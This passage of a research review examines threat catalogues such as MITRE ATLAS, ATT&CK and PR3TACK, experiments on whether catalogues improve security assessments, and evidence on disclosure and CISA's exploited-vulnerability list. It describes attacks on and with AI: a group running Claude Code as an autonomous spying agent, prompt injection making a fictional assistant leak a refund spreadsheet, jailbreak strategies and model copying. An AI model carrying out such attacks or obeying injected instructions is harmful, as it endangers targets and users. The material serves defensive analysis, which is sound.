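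Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, wrote that the team had worked out the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The evidence for this is thin, because all four cases came from researchers and so show what researchers tried first. The Center also proposes using a technique's maturity to estimate how likely it is in practice, but one recorded attack is enough for the top grade.

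### Attacks made with AI

Attackers can also use AI, for example to write malware. ATLAS was built for attacks on AI systems, whereas these attacks usually target ordinary computer networks. They are still a useful test of whether another catalogue, ATT&CK, keeps up with new attacks.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using Claude in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to show what the person was doing, summarised each one and matched the activity to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

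Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 people, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network. Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that added points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The 54 accounts involved in lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

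The number of techniques an attacker uses turned out to be a poor guide to risk, although security analysts often judge attackers by it. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The group with the highest possible score, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

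The group GTG-1002 was unusual in how it combined its techniques. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard network security testing tools and had the agent carry out much of a spying campaign on its own. The agent ran the attacks and decided what to do next, and the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. ATT&CK had IDs for the individual steps but none for an AI choosing and connecting them. Guru and colleagues conclude that the catalogue misses what sets the most dangerous of these attackers apart, and they want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques.

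Anthropic can study only the people it catches, and its detection improved during the year, which Guru and colleagues accept may explain part of the rise in risk. The risk score is Anthropic's own measure of how worrying an account is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Every observation fitted ATT&CK, which is unsurprising because the researchers were looking for ATT&CK techniques. The argument about orchestration depends heavily on one group.

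It is still a good argument, although one could reply that human gangs also plan and coordinate, and that ATT&CK has never listed good organisation as a technique. A defender who expects a human intruder to pause between steps will be too slow against an agent that doesn't, even if each step is familiar. Adding more techniques to the list would not solve this, because the change is in how fast the attack runs and how few people it needs.

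ATLAS already covered part of this. In January 2026, MITRE added the technique "Deploy AI Agent", in which an attacker launches an agent inside the victim's systems and lets it decide how to reach a goal. MITRE grades the technique as realized and notes that the attacker gives up some control. GTG-1002 ran its agent on its own machine, so the technique only partly matches what it did.

Anthropic said in June that it was discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. In October, MITRE added techniques for attacks on AI and attacks that use AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted break-in to Mexican government systems. Rees counts nine additions in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention orchestration. Even if one of the additions covers it, MITRE took almost a year to respond to a campaign that Anthropic had made public in November 2025.

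### Listing attacks that nobody has seen

A catalogue that lists only techniques already seen in real attacks comes too late for the first victims. PR3TACK, which appeared in July 2026, is meant to avoid this by listing techniques that seem plausible but that nobody has observed in a real attack. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian created it, according to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them*. It covers computer security in general, not only AI.

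Contributors describe a technique, explain why it should work, estimate the damage and suggest defences. PR3TACK then gives the entry one of three priorities:

- **High:** working code shows that the technique is possible.
- **Medium:** there is a technical argument for it, but nobody has tested it yet.
- **Low:** the idea comes from academic research or an investigation that is still under way.

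The entries fall under 17 tactics. Some resemble ATT&CK's, while others are new, such as gradually weakening a company's ability to recover by corrupting its backups. In one entry, attackers become a trusted supplier long before they plan to do harm, and the suggested defences are checking suppliers and auditing purchasing. In another, a device such as a keyboard contains harmless-looking built-in software that prepares an attack once someone plugs it in.

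PR3TACK differs from ATLAS less than this suggests, because ATLAS also includes attacks that only researchers have carried out. Most of PR3TACK's high-priority entries would therefore qualify for ATLAS if they concerned AI. The main difference is that entries in PR3TACK's middle group need only a good argument, while even MITRE's lowest grade requires someone to have shown that the technique works.

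MITRE has also moved toward listing attacks before attackers use them, for some kinds of equipment. In January 2026, MITRE (2026) released a catalogue of attacks on embedded systems, the small computers inside products such as vehicles and medical devices. It developed the catalogue with a US Air Force office that protects weapon systems, for which it makes little sense to wait for real cases. The catalogue is based on theoretical research and MITRE's own trial attacks.

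There are too many plausible attacks for a company to prepare for them all. If it spends time preparing for a keyboard that contains malicious software, it has less time to prepare for stolen passwords, which it will almost certainly face. In the programme for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference about ATT&CK, one speaker promised to show from operational data that attackers mostly repeat themselves and that past attacks predict future ones well. If that is right, a short list of old techniques would protect most companies better than a long list of new ones.

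Some attack methods have done real damage without being listed in ATT&CK, such as one in which the Revix ransomware shut down all of a victim's virtual machines. Such cases show that ATT&CK has gaps, but not that PR3TACK would have filled them in advance. A fair test would be to date every entry, wait a few years and count both the predictions that came true and the new attacks that nobody predicted. PR3TACK is only at version 0.1, so it has no such record yet.

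### Whether research attacks are realistic

A catalogue that lists attacks early may still list the wrong ones. Researchers get credit for clever new methods, while criminals want money and will use whatever is easiest. A catalogue based on research papers could therefore prepare defenders for attacks that criminals never use.

The grades in ATLAS give this objection some support. Researchers who want to fool a model usually have software calculate the smallest change that will work. MITRE lists three ways to do this and grades all of them as only demonstrated. It grades changing the input by hand, through trial and error, as realized. Neither the phishing gangs who redrew company logos nor the man who wore wigs to match forged driving licences needed to calculate their changes.

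Privacy attacks have made even less progress outside the laboratory. Since May 2021, ATLAS has listed one method for working out whether a person's record was in a model's training data and another for reconstructing the data itself. MITRE still grades both as only feasible. It's not obvious how a thief would make money from knowing that someone's record was in a training set, when breaking into the database would give them the whole record.

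However, hand-made attacks are easier to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can perfect an input in private and send it once, and MITRE warns that such preparation is hard to detect. Sophisticated methods may therefore be underrepresented among the known cases, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference, since criminals have little reason to use them while simple tricks work.

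A stronger reply is that attackers did eventually use some research attacks. Copying a model by collecting its answers was an academic exercise when Microsoft listed it in 2019, and ATLAS has included it since May 2021. MITRE now grades it as realized. Citing a report from Anthropic, MITRE describes in a newer entry large-scale campaigns that copy models through companies reselling access to AI services. Unlike the privacy attacks, copying gives the attacker something valuable, a good model at a fraction of the cost of developing one.

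The objection justifies reading research entries selectively, but not leaving them out. A defender can ask what an attacker would gain from a technique and whether there is an easier way to get it. For DeskHelp, the parcel company's fictional assistant, a hostile email is easy to send and the refund spreadsheet is valuable to an attacker, so the company should have taken prompt injection seriously in 2023, even though most of the evidence still came from researchers. It could reasonably have ignored an attack that required a copy of the model and a month of computation.

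### Whether publication helps attackers

Criminals can read a public catalogue too, and MITRE acknowledges in ATLAS that they use published research. One technique, "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis", is looking up existing work on how to attack the kind of model a victim uses. MITRE grades it as demonstrated. Another technique, graded as realized, is obtaining ready-made attack software. MITRE names three free programs that researchers use and warns that attackers could turn them into weapons.

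ATLAS itself can be a good place for someone who wants to misuse a model to start looking for methods. MITRE's entry on jailbreaks describes nine common strategies, from role play to disguising a request in code, and links to 14 sources, including a guide to jailbreaking and instructions for removing a model's tendency to refuse. MITRE has reason to include this material, since it needs to show its evidence and defenders need examples for their tests.

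The usual defence of publishing the catalogues is that the information is already public. MITRE bases its entries largely on papers, company blogs and news of attacks, so a determined attacker could find the same material. Defenders gain more from having it in one place, because they have to consider every route into a system while an attacker needs only one. Many defenders also knew very little at first, as Microsoft's 2020 interviews showed.

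A catalogue entry is also less immediately useful to an attacker than a vulnerability report. The React announcement identified which software to attack and which versions were still vulnerable. ATLAS's entry on prompt injection does not include the fact that DeskHelp exists or that it can open the refund spreadsheet. The attacker still has to find a target and write an email that works.

That last step is becoming easier, though. More than two-thirds of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to develop malware. A model that can write malware on request may be able to turn a general description of a technique into a working attack. Defenders can use the same models to turn the description into a test, but they have to fix whatever the test finds, which takes longer than exploiting it.

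Nobody seems to have measured how often criminals learn a technique from a catalogue. The risk of this is probably small for techniques criminals already use. It is larger for PR3TACK, which looks for ideas that attackers have not tried and encourages contributors to supply working code. Its organisers could reduce the risk by publishing the idea and the defences but holding back the code until suppliers have had time to act, as researchers do in coordinated disclosure.

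## Do threat catalogues help people find threats and choose defences?

Publishing a catalogue may help some attackers, so it matters how much it helps defenders. The simplest test is to give the catalogue to some people and not to others, have them all assess the same system, and compare their work. Researchers have rarely done this. The most useful experiments come from air traffic management, but their catalogues covered general threats such as intruders tricking staff, not attacks on AI.

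### Securing a remote control tower

In 2014 the European research project EMFASE ran two experiments on whether catalogues improve security assessments. Both concerned a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the airport from a distant centre through cameras and radar. Someone might tamper with the pictures or damage the cameras, so the tower needs both computer security and physical protection.

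Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, give the fullest account. The researchers listed in advance what needed protecting. Participants then identified threats and chose controls, or defences, following a risk assessment method that was new to all of them. Most participants had one of two catalogues:

| | Specialist catalogue | General catalogue |
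|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |
| Format | Paper only, because it was confidential | Paper index of about 55 pages, with the full version online |

Someone with a catalogue can copy out hundreds of threats without considering whether they matter, so Labunets and colleagues judged the work by its quality. They hired outside experts to rate each set of threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A set scored 2 if its threats or controls were not specific to the tower, 3 if some of them were relevant to it, 4 if they were specific to it, and 5 if the threats were important and the controls effective.

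The first experiment involved 18 master's students in nine teams of two. Five teams used the specialist catalogue and four the general one. *A First Empirical Evaluation Framework for Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students had an hour's introduction to the tower, eight hours of training in the method and at least six hours for their own assessment.

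Teams with the specialist catalogue scored slightly higher for their threats (an average of 3.33 against 3.08) and slightly lower for their controls (3.27 against 3.58). Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. The students still considered the specialist catalogue more useful. Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015), in *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, reported that the students also found it easier to use, but the 2023 analysis found no difference in ease of use. Every team had a catalogue, so the experiment cannot show whether having one helped.

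### Experts with and without a catalogue

The second experiment did include people without a catalogue. It involved 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies, who came for free training and worked alone over two days. Nine said they knew about security or privacy, four of whom had a catalogue and five of whom did not. The other six had no such knowledge, and all had a catalogue.

| Group | People | Average rating for threats | Average rating for controls |
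|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Non-experts with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The experts with a catalogue did much better than the experts without one. If catalogues made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time for threats (p = 0.02) and 3% for controls (p = 0.03). The result for threats is nearly as strong as a study of nine experts can produce. There are 126 ways to divide nine people into groups of four and five, so even if every catalogue user had beaten everyone else, the p-value would have been 2/126, or about 0.016.

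The result doesn't depend on one outstanding participant, either. Only one person's threats earned an "excellent", and the averages imply that this person was one of the four experts with a catalogue. The other three still averaged at least 3.8.

But with only nine people, two or three unusually careful ones in one group could produce the same gap, and Labunets and colleagues describe random assignment only for the student teams. They made 18 comparisons of this kind across the two experiments. Four had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would probably produce about one. The outside experts also agreed only moderately with one another about the ratings.

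The label "security expert" overstates the experience of these nine people. Only three of the 15 professionals had any experience of security risk assessment, and none had more than two years. The catalogue may have helped because its users knew something about security but had little practice in assessing it. A specialist who assesses security risks every week might gain less.

The experts with a catalogue rated the method no more useful than the experts without one did (3.64 against 3.77 out of 5). The students preferred the specialist catalogue even though it did not improve their work. People's opinions of a catalogue are therefore weak evidence of whether it helps them, and the same would be true of a survey in which security staff praised ATLAS.

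### Can a catalogue replace a security expert?

Security specialists are scarce and expensive, so companies would like other staff to assess threats with the help of a catalogue. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* that non-experts with catalogues found threats and controls of the same quality as those found by security experts without catalogues. But in 2023, Labunets and colleagues called the same comparison inconclusive.

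The two papers almost certainly use the same data. EMFASE lists only one experiment in which professionals worked with and without catalogues, held in 2014 with about 15 people. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* also thanks De Gramatica and another of the 2015 authors, in its acknowledgements, for helping to collect the data and organise the training. So the later paper analysed the same few people's results more carefully, rather than repeating the experiment and getting a different answer.

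The disagreement comes from the statistics. The 2015 claim of equal quality probably means that a test found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the groups were equal. Researchers would need evidence that any difference is small.

*Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) explains how an equivalence test works. The researchers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, here 0.7 points on the five-point scale. They then test whether the true difference is smaller than that in both directions.

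The non-experts averaged 0.3 points below the experts, which is within the 0.7-point limit. But the comparison included only 11 people. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that the non-experts' threats could truly have been anything from a full point worse to 0.4 points better. This range includes zero and extends beyond the limit, so the researchers could show neither a difference (p = 0.50) nor equivalence (p = 0.15). If the true difference was 0.3 points, they would have needed roughly 30 people in each group for a good chance of showing equivalence.

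Labunets reported these figures in 2016 but concluded that non-experts with catalogues could produce work of comparable quality. The more cautious 2023 conclusion is right. Even the 0.7-point limit is lenient, since it is most of the gap between "poor" and "fair". The researchers based it on how much people's answers typically varied in 36 samples from management research, not on how much worse a security assessment can be before it becomes dangerous.

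Matching these experts would not have been much of an achievement anyway, because without a catalogue they averaged 2.8, which is below "fair". Every non-expert had a catalogue, so there is no way to tell whether it improved their work. They might have done reasonably well without one. Labunets and colleagues cite research by Tuma and colleagues in which 70–80% of the threats listed by people new to threat analysis were correct, while security experts were almost always right.

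### Size, navigation and checklists

The participants' comments help explain why a catalogue might be more useful to experts. Several people found the general catalogue hard to navigate. One professional without a catalogue watched colleagues using the general one and said they "were lost in the pages" and always came up with the same two or three items. By contrast, someone with the specialist catalogue read only the titles and found enough to write about. That is easier, but a person who reads only the titles may miss a lot.

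Participants also wanted to get from a threat to its controls quickly. The specialist catalogue lists the controls with each threat, and one user described choosing them as mechanical. The general catalogue keeps the links in a separate section, and one user complained that there was no direct link. Direct links save time, but they could encourage people to accept the listed control without checking whether it suits their system.

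Non-experts used the catalogues as a starting point and were generally satisfied, although Labunets notes that they could not judge the quality of what they found. Experts preferred to think of threats themselves first and then check the catalogue for any they had forgotten. They were also more critical, complaining that the entries were too general. This may explain the ratings, since an expert can recognise which general entry matters for a control tower and work out what it would mean there. However, no group tried both ways of working, so the experiments do not show that using a catalogue as a checklist causes better results.

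Participants agreed that a catalogue gives people a common vocabulary, and those who worked without a catalogue missed that vocabulary most. Sharing one may matter more in a company than in the experiment, where the professionals worked alone and did not have to reach an agreement.

ATLAS avoids some of these problems. It has 178 entries, compared with 621 threats in the general catalogue, and each technique links to its mitigations. The designers of DeskHelp, the parcel company's fictional assistant, could start with the 27 entries that apply only to AI agents. If they followed the experts' example, they would write down their own worries before opening ATLAS. This advice is sensible, but it comes from interviews about printed catalogues in another field.

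### Ready-made defences

In another experiment, Yskout and colleagues (2015) tested whether security patterns help designers with limited security expertise to design safer software. A security pattern describes a common security problem and a standard way to solve it, so it resembles a mitigation in ATLAS more than an attack technique. According to Labunets and colleagues, designers who used the patterns did not produce more secure designs, and the researchers could not show that these designers worked more productively either.

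This result is a reason to doubt that a list of good defences will be enough for inexperienced designers. It does not prove that the patterns were useless, just as the lack of a significant difference in the air traffic experiment did not prove that the two groups were equal. Labunets also cites research on patterns for ordinary software design, which found that the best-known set is hard to use and does not help novices learn about design.

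People may also need a method for using a catalogue. Labunets describes an experiment in which people had to identify the qualities a piece of software should have. They did significantly better with both a catalogue and a systematic method than with only one. The air traffic researchers taught everyone a method and had an expert on hand to explain it, so their results may be too optimistic for a company that simply sends its engineers a link to ATLAS.

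### Threat modelling in New York

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite combination, a method without a catalogue. They taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. None of the 25 had used threat modelling in practice before.

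The method is called Center of Gravity and comes from 19th-century military strategy. Employees start with their objective, list everything that supports it and pick the asset that all the others depend on. They then work out what that asset needs, what could make it fail, who or what could cause the failure, and how to prevent it. In an hour-long class, the employees practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop. Each then applied the method to their own job in an individual session.

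Employees took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan, and together they proposed 147 measures. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders thought that 24 of the 25 plans would probably deal with the threats, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a fake plan to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

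After 30 days, 20 of the 25 employees said they were using ideas from threat modelling in their daily work, and 21 had carried out at least one of their proposals. Stevens and colleagues also examined the agency's security records for the first 120 days and traced three results to the employees' plans:

| What the agency did | Result |
|---|---|
| Put 1,331 new sensors on computers it had not been monitoring | Blocked 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
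| Required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts | Stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges |
| Paid outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours | Found and fixed three flaws in a public web server |

Few studies of security training check whether it stopped any real attacks, so these results are valuable. But the study had no comparison group, and the sensors would have detected the same intrusions no matter who suggested installing them. Nobody had monitored those computers before, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 541.

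The training probably prompted the agency to take these steps, or at least to take them sooner. Stevens and colleagues point out that the agency already followed official security standards and still had not taken these simple steps. Within a week of the individual sessions, employees had turned a meeting-room wall into a list of urgent jobs from their plans. But the agency might have made the changes without the training, since asking for a second proof of identity was already common advice, and the city reorganised the agency halfway through the study, which might have brought in new defences anyway.

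The employees managed this without a catalogue of attacks, and some of the problems they found would not be in one. Four employees realised that the agency relied too much on personal relationships with other organisations, which could disappear when people changed jobs. Others worried about power cuts or a typing mistake in a configuration file.

Conversely, people using a method without a catalogue can miss attacks they have never heard of. By asking what DeskHelp needs and what it can open, its designers would probably realise that the refund spreadsheet was at risk. But if they had never heard of prompt injection, they might not realise that an ordinary customer could steal the spreadsheet by sending an email. A catalogue should be most useful for unfamiliar attacks like this. The New York study could not test that, because all its participants used the same method and none had a catalogue.

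### Experiments with AI catalogues

The closest study of AI systems is *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which tests ThreatFinderAI, a tool that partly automates the search for threats. Four people together assessed the design of an AI system for healthcare. Two were experts in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They found 44 threats, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's collection.

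This shows that even a mixed team of experts may leave out threats that a systematic list includes. The longer list isn't necessarily better, because the other 52 threats might be serious ones that the experts overlooked, or they might hardly matter for this system. The air traffic researchers avoided counting threats for this reason. People who tried the tool also disagreed about how easy it was to use. One participant's answers gave it a usability score of 85 out of 100, while two others' gave it 52.5.

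Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives ATLAS, the OWASP list or the NIST taxonomy to one group and withholds it from another, although a small or recent one could exist. Researchers could run one by giving about a hundred engineers the plans for an assistant like DeskHelp and teaching them all the same method, but letting only half use ATLAS. Both halves should include people with and without security experience, to show whether the catalogue helps beginners. The researchers could then build the assistants the engineers designed, send each one hostile emails and count how many leaked the refund spreadsheet. That would measure security more directly than an expert's rating of a list of threats.

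## What did disclosure, lists of exploited flaws and technique catalogues achieve in conventional cybersecurity?

Conventional security has used similar instruments for longer, and researchers have measured some of their effects. Disclosure is supposed to make suppliers release patches sooner, and the US government's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) is supposed to make users install them sooner. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems, has no such simple goal, so people often judge a security product by the share of ATT&CK techniques it claims to detect.

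### Disclosure and the speed of patches

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists tells attackers about it as well as users. Supporters argue that the risk is worth taking because some suppliers do little until their customers find out. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disclosure changed how quickly suppliers released patches, using records from the coordination centre CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It also estimated the effects of the flaw's severity and the type of supplier.

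Disclosure made suppliers 137% more likely to patch at any given moment, or about 2.4 times as likely, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 2010 journal version reports nearly the same effect, with suppliers almost two and a half times as likely to patch. For example, if a supplier has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait is 50 days. If disclosure raises that chance to 4.7%, the average wait falls to about 21 days.

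Suppliers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source suppliers were faster than others. Suppliers were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC has better contacts at suppliers and gives them a useful analysis. So a competent coordinator, and not only the prospect of bad publicity, may speed up repairs.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering research, plotted how long the flaws in Arora and colleagues' study, from 2001 to 2003, had stayed unpatched, and found no support for the popular belief that publicity makes suppliers patch faster. But a simple plot can mislead if researchers publish minor flaws immediately and report dangerous ones privately. Suppliers fix dangerous flaws first, so the public flaws would seem slow to be patched even if publicity helped. Arora and colleagues' estimate is more believable than the plot because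 it takes severity into account. It is good evidence that disclosure speeds up patches, but weaker evidence of how much, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish.

Publishing working attack code is riskier than publishing a description of the flaw. Kenna Security, which sold vulnerability management software, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start but did not make companies treat the problem as urgent, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This fits the compromise in coordinated disclosure, where the supplier faces a publication date but attackers don't get the details straight away.

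A patch protects only those who install it. When React's developers released one in December 2025, reports of attacks followed within about a day. By then, users' protection depended on how quickly they installed the patch.

### Do organisations fix listed flaws faster?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021 because federal agencies had far more flaws than they could fix. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, estimates that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. They used 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

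The directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines and granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't fix a system in time had to take it off the network. Agencies also had to report their progress, increasingly through an automated dashboard. However, SecurityWeek notes that the directive had no penalty for missing a deadline.

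The best-known evaluation comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and sells ratings of other companies' security. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's scans to study how long flaws went unfixed. The sample covered 1.4 million organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed in the catalogue and 621 days if it wasn't. Organisations still missed CISA's deadline for more than 60% of the listed flaws.

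CISA's own figures are much smaller. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reported that the average repair was nine days faster for listed flaws than for unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet.

Bitsight and CISA measured different organisations, which probably explains part of the gap between 447 and nine days. Bitsight looked at companies, schools and local governments around the world, many of which may never have heard of the list. CISA mostly works with federal agencies and organisations signed up for its scanning service, and these probably patch faster in general. CISA also reported an average, while Bitsight reported a median. An average time to repair normally leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so if organisations neglect unlisted flaws for years, many of the slowest cases are missing from the comparison.

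### How much of the difference is due to the list?

Neither figure measures the effect of the list alone, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, and these would get more attention anyway. Suppliers send urgent warnings about them, journalists write about them, and scanning software marks them as critical. Bitsight also found that organisations fixed listed flaws known to feature in ransomware attacks 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws, according to The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. All of these flaws were on the list, so something besides listing must explain the difference. CISA marks the ransomware flaws in the list, which may have contributed, but fear of ransomware could explain it equally well.

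The entry rules also bias the comparison, because CISA lists a flaw only if it has a remedy. Unlisted flaws include some that nobody can fix yet, and those will stay open. Listed flaws would therefore probably be fixed faster than unlisted ones even if the catalogue had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Comparing flaws of similar severity reduces the problem. Bitsight says that organisations fixed listed flaws significantly faster than unlisted ones of similar severity, so severity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

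Severity scores don't capture everything that makes a flaw urgent, so even comparing flaws with the same severity level is imperfect. A better test would track how quickly a flaw was repaired before and after CISA listed it, and compare it with similar flaws that attackers were also exploiting but CISA had not yet listed. If repairs sped up on the day of listing and only for the listed flaw, the list would be the likely cause.

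There is better evidence that deadlines help. Bitsight found that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline, which the others met about 40% of the time. Everyone could read the list, so publicity cannot easily explain the gap. CISA similarly reported that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, but by only 31% among the state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that used its scanning service.

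If both groups had started with 20% of their listed flaws exposed for that long, the federal share would have fallen to 5.6% and the other group's share to 13.8%. But CISA did not publish the starting shares, and a group that starts with a worse record has more room to improve. Federal agencies also had a shared dashboard and may have had more money. The comparisons therefore support the federal arrangement of deadlines, reporting and help from CISA as a whole, but they do not show how much each part contributed.

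### A growing list and a growing backlog

Newer data come from Qualys, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities and automating their repair. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* uses more than a billion repair records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is one listed flaw on one machine. The share of critical listed flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. Qualys concludes that people can no longer keep up and that companies need automated repairs.

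After working with Verizon on its annual data breach report, Qualys wrote an appendix with figures for all listed flaws, not only critical ones, and these are less gloomy. Each year in this table runs from November to October.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Still open 7 days after listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
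| Still open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Median days from detection to repair, repaired flaws only | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

By the 28-day measure, organisations improved for two years and then lost roughly half of the gain. They still did better in 2024–25 than when the list began, although Qualys warns that the first year was unusual because the list was new. The seven-day measure shows no steady trend. The headline figure therefore does not show that organisations have been getting slower ever since 2022.

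The last row shows why an average or median repair time can mislead. In the two most recent years, the typical repaired flaw took nine days to fix, yet the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. The nine-day figure excludes flaws that nobody repaired. Qualys attributes the increase to workload, since the number of records grew by 78% in a year while the number of organisations grew only modestly. This is plausible, but the newest flaws may also have been in products that are harder to patch, or customers may have started scanning machines they had ignored before.

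Verizon's report suggests that the problem is widespread. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by Tenable, another security vendor that contributed data, says organisations fixed only 26% of listed vulnerabilities and had nearly 50% more of them to patch in 2025. In Qualys's records, by contrast, organisations had closed 91.1% of cases by the end of the latest period. The two figures presumably measure different things. For example, a company that patches 99 of its 100 servers has closed nearly all its cases but hasn't fully fixed the flaw.

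None of this measures the list's effect, because Qualys did not compare listed flaws with unlisted ones. Some of the recorded repairs cannot have resulted from the list, since in 2024–25 organisations had fixed 12.1% of the cases before CISA listed the flaw. They presumably acted on a supplier's warning, through routine updates or on their own judgement.

The list also often comes too late to protect the first victims. Qualys examined 52 listed flaws for which it had a full history, and attackers had used 26 of them before the flaws were public. The 52 were probably more prominent than most, so the proportion may not hold for the whole list. But a late warning can still be useful when owners are slow to patch. Attackers were using a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, software that runs network equipment, 30 days before disclosure, and the average organisation took 263 days to fix it. An organisation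 that patched in the first month because of the list would have avoided many months of exposure.

### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the old deadlines with a new directive, BOD 26-04. Agencies now set each deadline by answering four questions, about exposure to the internet, automation, the attacker's control and whether the flaw is on the KEV list. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

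| Open to the internet? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if unlisted | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
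| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

Listing a flaw shortens the deadline in every row except the last, where it adds the check. The directive also lets agencies put off fixing some unlisted flaws until the next upgrade, so that staff have time for the urgent ones. This is a reasonable response to a backlog that grows faster than the workforce. But it depends on agencies answering the questions correctly. An agency that doesn't know a server is open to the internet will give itself too much time to fix the server's flaws.

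The check for intruders is needed because an agency can meet a patching deadline and still have attackers in its systems, if they used the flaw before a patch existed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended timetable. Within two hours of the listing, the agency decides whether it needs a check. It then preserves evidence that a restart would destroy, applies the patch, and has a report on any intrusion ready within 72 hours.

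The directive, reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, also requires agencies to label every system that outsiders can reach and to report on listed flaws automatically through the dashboard. Agencies without full automation must submit their data by hand. CISA must review the deadlines each year using evidence. Agencies have 180 days from the date of issue, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt its matching rules. It is therefore too early to know whether the shorter deadlines make agencies faster or just lead them to miss more deadlines.

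### Counting the techniques a product covers

A security team can't install a patch against most techniques in ATT&CK, so it has no repair time to measure. Many teams instead measure coverage, the share of ATT&CK's techniques for which they have a detection or control. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. They also found 19 vendors that mentioned ATT&CK in their advertising, and noted that insurers might begin to use coverage when setting premiums.

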